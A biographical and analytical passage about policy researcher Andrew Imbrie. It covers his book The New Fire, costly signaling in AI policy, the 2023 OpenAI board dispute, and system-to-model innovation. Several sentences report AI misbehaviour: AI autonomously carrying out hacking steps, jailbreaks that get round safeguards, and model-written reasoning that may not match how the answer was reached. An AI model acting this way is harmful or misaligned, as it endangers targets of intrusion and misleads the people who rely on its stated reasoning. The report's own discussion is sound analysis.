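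In 2024 Imbrie added that democracies can correct their mistakes because leaders answer to citizens and hear from more people before deciding. This is plausible for mistakes citizens can see, but a faulty targeting system or a secret surveillance program may go uncorrected for a long time in a democracy too.

He also said that democracies' partnerships tend to be "more enduring and less transactional" than those of autocracies. That claim has held up poorly for the United States, whose alliances Scott and Pan described two years later as fraying.

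The claim about tyranny is harder to judge because Buchanan and Imbrie argued only that AI need not favor it. According to *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency and has undoubtedly become a crucial tool of repression. Activists also use it to organize and to expose corruption, which autocrats now find much harder to hide. This evidence fits the book's view that politics will decide the outcome, but it does not show that the two effects are equally strong. A government with access to a whole country's cameras and phone records has a large advantage over a group of activists.

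### What the reviewers thought

Voorhees, a cybersecurity analyst, liked the book's balance. He considered much of the writing about AI, democracy and China alarmist, and called *The New Fire* "a necessary corrective". He was less impressed by its recommendations. Governments had already tried some of the changes it proposes for American education and immigration, he wrote, and others were politically impractical. This is a serious complaint, because Buchanan and Imbrie's optimism that democracies can win depends on governments adopting the right policies.

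He also thought they had underestimated the obstacles facing Xi, which he believed could easily keep China from becoming the innovator Xi wants. That view has looked doubtful since January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that rivaled leading American ones. He made a better point when he said the hacking chapter dwelt on attackers and left out much of what defenders were doing, even though defenders increasingly need AI to cope with the volume of data and the speed of attacks.

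Ringquist, a US Army officer who teaches at the Command and General Staff College, thought the chapters on hacking and deception might be the most useful, since commanders could use them to plan both defenses and attacks. He found little to fault, but he was more worried about democracies than the book's hopeful ending might suggest. He imagined a government using autonomous crowd-control systems in a riot they were not programmed to handle. He also noted that many countries that can choose between American and Chinese ways of using AI have not chosen the American one.

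### The book after ChatGPT

The book's emphasis on computing power has held up well. In 2020 researchers who later founded Anthropic published "scaling laws", which showed that language models improved predictably as developers used more computing power, data and parameters. Buchanan said in late 2025 that the pattern had lasted for five years and that he saw no sign of progress slowing. He mentioned AlphaEvolve, a Google system that found faster ways to do some of the calculations used in training AI. This use of AI to help build its successors fits the book's comparison of AI to fire better than any example Buchanan and Imbrie had when they wrote it.

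Chips have been less reliable as a political tool. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan for ChinaTalk, noted that China's imports of chipmaking equipment doubled after the 2022 controls. Buchanan defended the policy but wished it had gone further sooner. He said a lead in computing power only provides more time. He helped make the policy and advises an AI company, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

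The warnings about hacking were also right. The machines in the Pentagon's 2016 hacking contest could compete against each other but were far worse than the best people. By 2025, Google's Big Sleep system was finding serious flaws that software makers did not know about, and Anthropic had reported that AI autonomously carried out key steps of a hacking operation it attributed to China. Buchanan has since moved closer to Voorhees's view on defense. He thinks AI could eventually favor defenders, because a company could find and fix flaws in its software before release, although he expects a difficult transition first.

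Buchanan and Imbrie compared AI to a lazy student who gets the right answer but "rarely shows its work". This minor claim has dated, since many models now write out their reasoning at length. The underlying problem remains, because the written steps may not match how the model reached its answer.

*The New Fire* overestimated how readily democratic governments would use AI. American companies kept inventing, as Buchanan and Imbrie expected, but the US government was slow to adopt their inventions. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that for essentially his whole time in the White House, staff could not use the new AI tools on government computers, even on unclassified networks. He compared the danger of slow adoption to the history of the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War and Germany used against them in the Second. The publisher's description of his next book, *The Bitter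 Struggle* (2026), written with his former White House colleague Tantum Collins, says more bluntly of democracies' efforts to deploy AI that "so far, they are failing."

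## The UN mission, the Georgetown professorship and research since 2023

After finishing *The New Fire* with Buchanan, Imbrie returned to government as a senior adviser at the US Mission to the United Nations in New York. He advised the ambassador and deputy ambassador on cyber and emerging technology policy, according to CSET's profile, *Andrew Imbrie*. Lawfare's profile of the same title describes the job almost identically. Neither profile gives dates or specific duties.

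Judging by his publications, Imbrie probably worked at the mission at some point between late 2021 and the fall of 2023. CSET published his study of China and Russia in August 2021. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, a one-page guide to a paper from October 2023, lists him as the contact, at a Georgetown address. Both dates are uncertain, because a research center can publish a study after its author has left and people sometimes keep a university address between jobs. Linda Thomas-Greenfield was the ambassador throughout that period.

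The Security Council discussed technology at least twice in those years. The United States convened a meeting on digital technologies and security in May 2022, and Britain convened the council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. Imbrie's profiles do not link him to either meeting. In March 2024, probably after he had left the mission, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted.

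### Return to Georgetown

Imbrie returned to Georgetown's School of Foreign Service as Associate Professor of the Practice in the Gracias Chair in Security and Emerging Technology. Universities give "professor of the practice" posts to people qualified largely by professional experience, and Imbrie has spent much of his career in government. He is also an affiliate of CSET and has kept publishing there. According to Georgetown, he has traveled to more than 60 countries and is married to Teresa Eder, a foreign policy analyst and journalist.

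He taught at Georgetown long before he held the chair. According to a CNAS profile written while he was a senior fellow at CSET, he taught foreign policy speechwriting and rhetoric to graduate and undergraduate students. The chair's name suggests that he now teaches technology and security as well, but his Georgetown profile lists no courses.

### Costly signals

In 2019 Imbrie and Elsa Kania had argued that rival powers should talk to each other about AI safety, which left open why either side should believe the other. Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner took up that question in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Daniels was a fellow at CSET, and Toner was its director of strategy and a member of OpenAI's board.

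Their answer was the costly signal, a statement or action whose sender would lose money, reputation or political support by going back on it. Governments can easily promise never to field an untested weapon, whether or not they mean it. A rival learns something from the promise only when breaking it would do enough damage to deter insincere governments from making it.

*Decoding Intentions* covers four kinds of costly signal, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) credits to a 2021 article by the political scientist Kai Quek. The military examples below come from *Demonstrating Restraint*, which takes most of them from Quek, and the AI examples come from *Decoding Intentions*.

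| Signal | When the sender pays | Military or diplomatic example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only for breaking its word | A public promise that voters and other governments will remember | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Building a nuclear base in another country | Large testing facilities, or license requirements for AI algorithms |
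| Installment costs | In the future, whatever it does | Maintaining that base | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the use of AI chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the cost | Bomb shelters, which cut a country's losses if it goes to war | AI models that people can interpret more easily |

Strictly speaking, only tying hands involves a penalty for backing down. A government that has built a testing center has spent the money whether or not it keeps its word. The center is still evidence of the government's intentions if only a government that cared about testing would have paid for it. Interpretable models are also expensive to develop, but they make checking easier, so a company that really intends to check its systems recovers part of its investment and a careless one doesn't.

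Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the scheme to three cases: military AI and autonomy, the US government's support for "democratic AI", and companies' releases of large language models. They used "democratic AI" to mean systems that embody commitments to human rights, civil liberties, data protection and privacy. According to CSET, they warned that promoting it could cause a rift with partners who don't share these principles and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. But by their own logic, the risk of being accused of hypocrisy for abandoning the principles helps make US support for them credible.

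They acknowledged the method's limits. A government may have to reveal a capability or private information to prove its intentions. Companies may think about costs differently from governments, and officials can misread a signal when they don't know the technology well. Signals can also contradict each other. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington could message Moscow over a direct hotline, but today many more governments and companies send signals, often unintentionally. Imbrie and his two co-authors therefore wanted officials to practice with costly signals in tabletop exercises and to discuss them with allies and rivals before a crisis.

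In December 2023 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists ran an op-ed that applied the idea to President Biden's executive order on AI. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) names only Daniels as its author. Imbrie may have been a coauthor, since CSET also lists the piece on his page and Georgetown includes the Bulletin among the outlets that have published him.

### Claude and ChatGPT

The case study on language models compares how two companies tried to show that they took safety seriously. OpenAI published a "system card" with its GPT-4 model in March 2023, describing the model's risks and the tests it had gone through. Anthropic delayed the release of its chatbot, Claude.

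Imbrie and his coauthors thought the system card had been useful to researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks and was well received by them, but had done less to convince anyone else of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous "research preview". Its customers were already widely using the underlying model, GPT-3.5, which is presumably why the company didn't think it needed to publish such detailed safety tests. But ChatGPT was a sensation, and competitors rushed or bypassed their own safety and ethics reviews to catch up. Google created a "green lane" for faster releases. The three authors wrote that this looked much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They also noted criticism of OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of the people who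 labeled its data, and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

Anthropic, by contrast, held Claude back until another company had released a product of similar ability. Imbrie and his co-authors wrote that this showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost because Anthropic could not recover it later. In their view, the company had accepted the loss to encourage responsible norms across the industry, which made its safety promises more credible.

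Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since given a similar reason. According to NDTV, he said on a podcast that releasing an early version of Claude in 2022 could have pressured other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. NDTV also reports that Anthropic lost its lead in the market by holding the model back.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. It judges ChatGPT by its effects, which OpenAI didn't foresee, and Claude's delay mostly by its motive. The delay did not prevent the race, since ChatGPT started it anyway. No one outside Anthropic could observe the delay in 2022, so it became a signal only once the company talked about it, and outsiders then had to trust the company's stated reason. A developer might also hold back a chatbot because the product isn't ready or because the company lacks the computing power to serve many users. The lost revenue would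 be the same in each case, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the size of the loss.

Still, the case shows why the authors thought actions count for more than documents, though it has become more complicated since 2023. In early 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The revised policy promises delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." This is close to what Anthropic did in 2022, when it waited only until a rival had a comparable product. But the revision also shows how weak a public commitment can be when the company can rewrite it. In the same period Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude.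 That refusal fits the theory better than the 2022 delay does, because outsiders could see both the refusal and what Anthropic lost by it.

### The dispute at OpenAI

The paper became part of a well-known dispute in the AI industry a few weeks after it came out, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Toner to discuss it. In an email to colleagues, he complained that it seemed to criticize OpenAI's safety work while praising Anthropic's approach, according to the New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023). Altman wrote that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI over its data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he added. Toner defended it as an academic paper about how hard it is for the public to understand the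 intentions of countries and companies developing AI.

Both descriptions are fair but incomplete. The paper is mainly about governments, and OpenAI appears in one of its three case studies, where it clearly comes off worse than Anthropic.

The board removed Altman on November 17, 2023, but he returned within five days, and Toner left the board. The Times reported that Altman had tried to push Toner off the board because of the paper. It presented the paper as one of several tensions, though some readers concluded that it had caused the attempt to remove him. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. On the TED AI Show in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had lied to other directors about her after the paper appeared, to get her removed, but that the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire him. A review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI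 summarized in March 2024, found a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman.

If Toner is right, the paper mattered only because of how Altman reacted to it, and his reaction merely added to doubts the directors already had. The timing gives her account some support, and a few pages in a think tank report would be a strange reason to dismiss the head of a major company. But both she and Altman were parties to the dispute.

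In these accounts, Imbrie's only role in the dispute is having written the paper with Toner. Altman complained in his email that criticism carried weight when it came from a director. Imbrie and Daniels were not directors, which also explains why Imbrie would not have been a target.

### Can a country promise restraint?

Patell and Guest, researchers at two AI policy institutes, have since applied the four kinds of signal to a more extreme case, in which the United States seems about to build AI powerful enough to dominate every other country. A rival that feared for its survival might attack first. They ask whether Washington could convince the rival that it would not use such an advantage to threaten the rival's existence.

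They draw little on *Decoding Intentions*. They take the four kinds of signal from Quek and cite the paper in a footnote as one that cites Quek. But their argument is a good test of how far the scheme can be applied.

Suppose a sincere country gains *s* from being believed and a bluffing one gains *b*. A sunk cost of *c* distinguishes them only if *c* is less than *s* but greater than *b*, so that only the sincere country is willing to bear it. Patell and Guest argue that overwhelming AI power makes *b* greater than *s*, because both countries want to avoid a preventive war but the bluffer also gains the chance to dominate its rivals afterwards. The bluffer would then accept any sunk cost that the sincere country would accept. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

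Tying hands could work in principle, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeded the gains, which might be enormous. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other governments may no longer be able to. A later administration also might not share the aims of the one that made the promise. Patell and Guest see more hope in reducible costs, such as assets that the United States could put in escrow and get back only if it kept its word. But it is unclear whether any deposit could be large enough.

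These objections concern the hardest case. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would probably be unsure whether such dominance was possible or whether Washington wanted it, so weaker reassurance might be enough. Imbrie and his coauthors were mostly concerned with misunderstandings among countries that would have to keep dealing with each other. In that situation, a reputation for keeping promises matters more, and a costly signal is more likely to work.

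### From systems to models

Imbrie and Buchanan had rejected the comparison of AI with electricity as too rosy. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025) used it to make a different point in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, which opens with Thomas Edison's plan to light lower Manhattan. Factories had to change their layouts to benefit from electric power, and their demand for reliable power then led to better generators and grids. Schiestle and Imbrie thought AI might develop in a similar way, with people who use the models helping to improve them. The brief, published in July 2025, is the latest work by Imbrie listed on his CSET page.

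It distinguishes a model from a compound AI system, which is a set of components, at least one of them an AI model, that together carry out a task. A self-driving car can use separate networks for its cameras and radar and combine their predictions, which makes a compound system. Or its designers can train a single model on all the sensors at once. Since either design can do the job, engineers working on one can learn from the other. Schiestle and Imbrie describe four pathways for such progress:

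- **Model to model:** one model inspires a better one, as with the winners of the ImageNet image recognition contest from 2012 to 2017.
- **Model to system:** a model's new ability lets people build something around it. Language models can use information in a prompt, for example, so developers built systems that look up documents and add them to the user's question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.
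- **System to system:** developers fix a system's weaknesses by changing its parts. Some retrieval systems now use a graph of linked facts, which helps with highly structured information.
- **System to model:** developers build what the extra components did into the model itself.

The argument depends on the fourth pathway, the only one through which work on systems built on top of models could improve the models themselves. Through it, a small company or university group that can't afford to train a leading model could still influence the next one.

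Their main example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had two neural networks. The policy network proposed moves and the value network estimated who was winning, while a search procedure looked ahead at promising continuations. The policy network began by learning from the games of human experts, and the value network then learned to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself. In 2017 DeepMind replaced the two networks with a single one that did both jobs, and trained it only on games it played against itself. The new program, AlphaGo Zero, beat the old one 100 games to 0 after three days of training. Schiestle and Imbrie explain that a shared network could learn more efficient representations for both choosing moves and judging positions.

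DeepMind's 2017 paper supports this, but also shows that other changes mattered. Merging the networks added about 600 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and a better network design added about 600 more. A player rated 600 points higher should win about 97 percent of the time. Schiestle and Imbrie also overstate how much less hardware AlphaGo Zero needed. They say it trained on four specialized chips, compared with 48 for AlphaGo, but DeepMind gave those figures for the match between the two programs, and the training took far more computing power.

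The example does not fit their definition perfectly either. DeepMind had merged two components of a compound system, but the result, AlphaGo Zero, was still a compound system because it relied on a separate search procedure when it played, and was much weaker without it.

OpenAI's o1 is a clearer case. Users had found that language models did better when told to reason step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, and OpenAI trained o1 to do this by default. Schiestle and Imbrie also discuss an example from AI safety. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety had found ways to steer a finished model by adjusting its internal representations of concepts such as honesty. They then used what they had learned to train "circuit breakers" into models, which interrupt the internal processes that lead to harmful answers. The circuit breakers worked better than training a model to refuse,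 with only a small loss of helpfulness.

The circuit breakers and OneGen support the claim about outsiders better than AlphaGo and o1 do. DeepMind built both versions of AlphaGo, and OpenAI was already a leading lab when it trained o1. The circuit breakers came from a nonprofit and the company its researchers founded. Researchers with China's Ant Group developed OneGen, which combines retrieval and text generation in one model, though Schiestle and Imbrie acknowledge that there was no evidence yet of wide adoption. The circuit breakers and OneGen show that small groups can find useful ideas, but not how often those ideas end up in the leading models.

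Their policy advice is to "protect", "diffuse" and "anticipate". To protect smaller companies, governments could subsidize safety testing and exercises in which experts try to break a system. They could also map the firms, researchers and infrastructure involved. To diffuse innovation, the National AI Research Resource, a US program that gives researchers access to computing power, should help them run existing models as well as train new ones. To anticipate what comes next, governments should watch which countries are building AI into working systems and make new research agreements with allies.

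Schiestle and Imbrie expect countries that exploit system-level innovations faster to gain crucial economic and military advantages. Their account of o1 suggests such a lead can be short. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, and two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that used the same approach and beat o1 on two mathematics benchmarks. If good ideas spread that fast, helping small American companies find them will also help their foreign competitors, and the advantage will go to whichever country uses them first.
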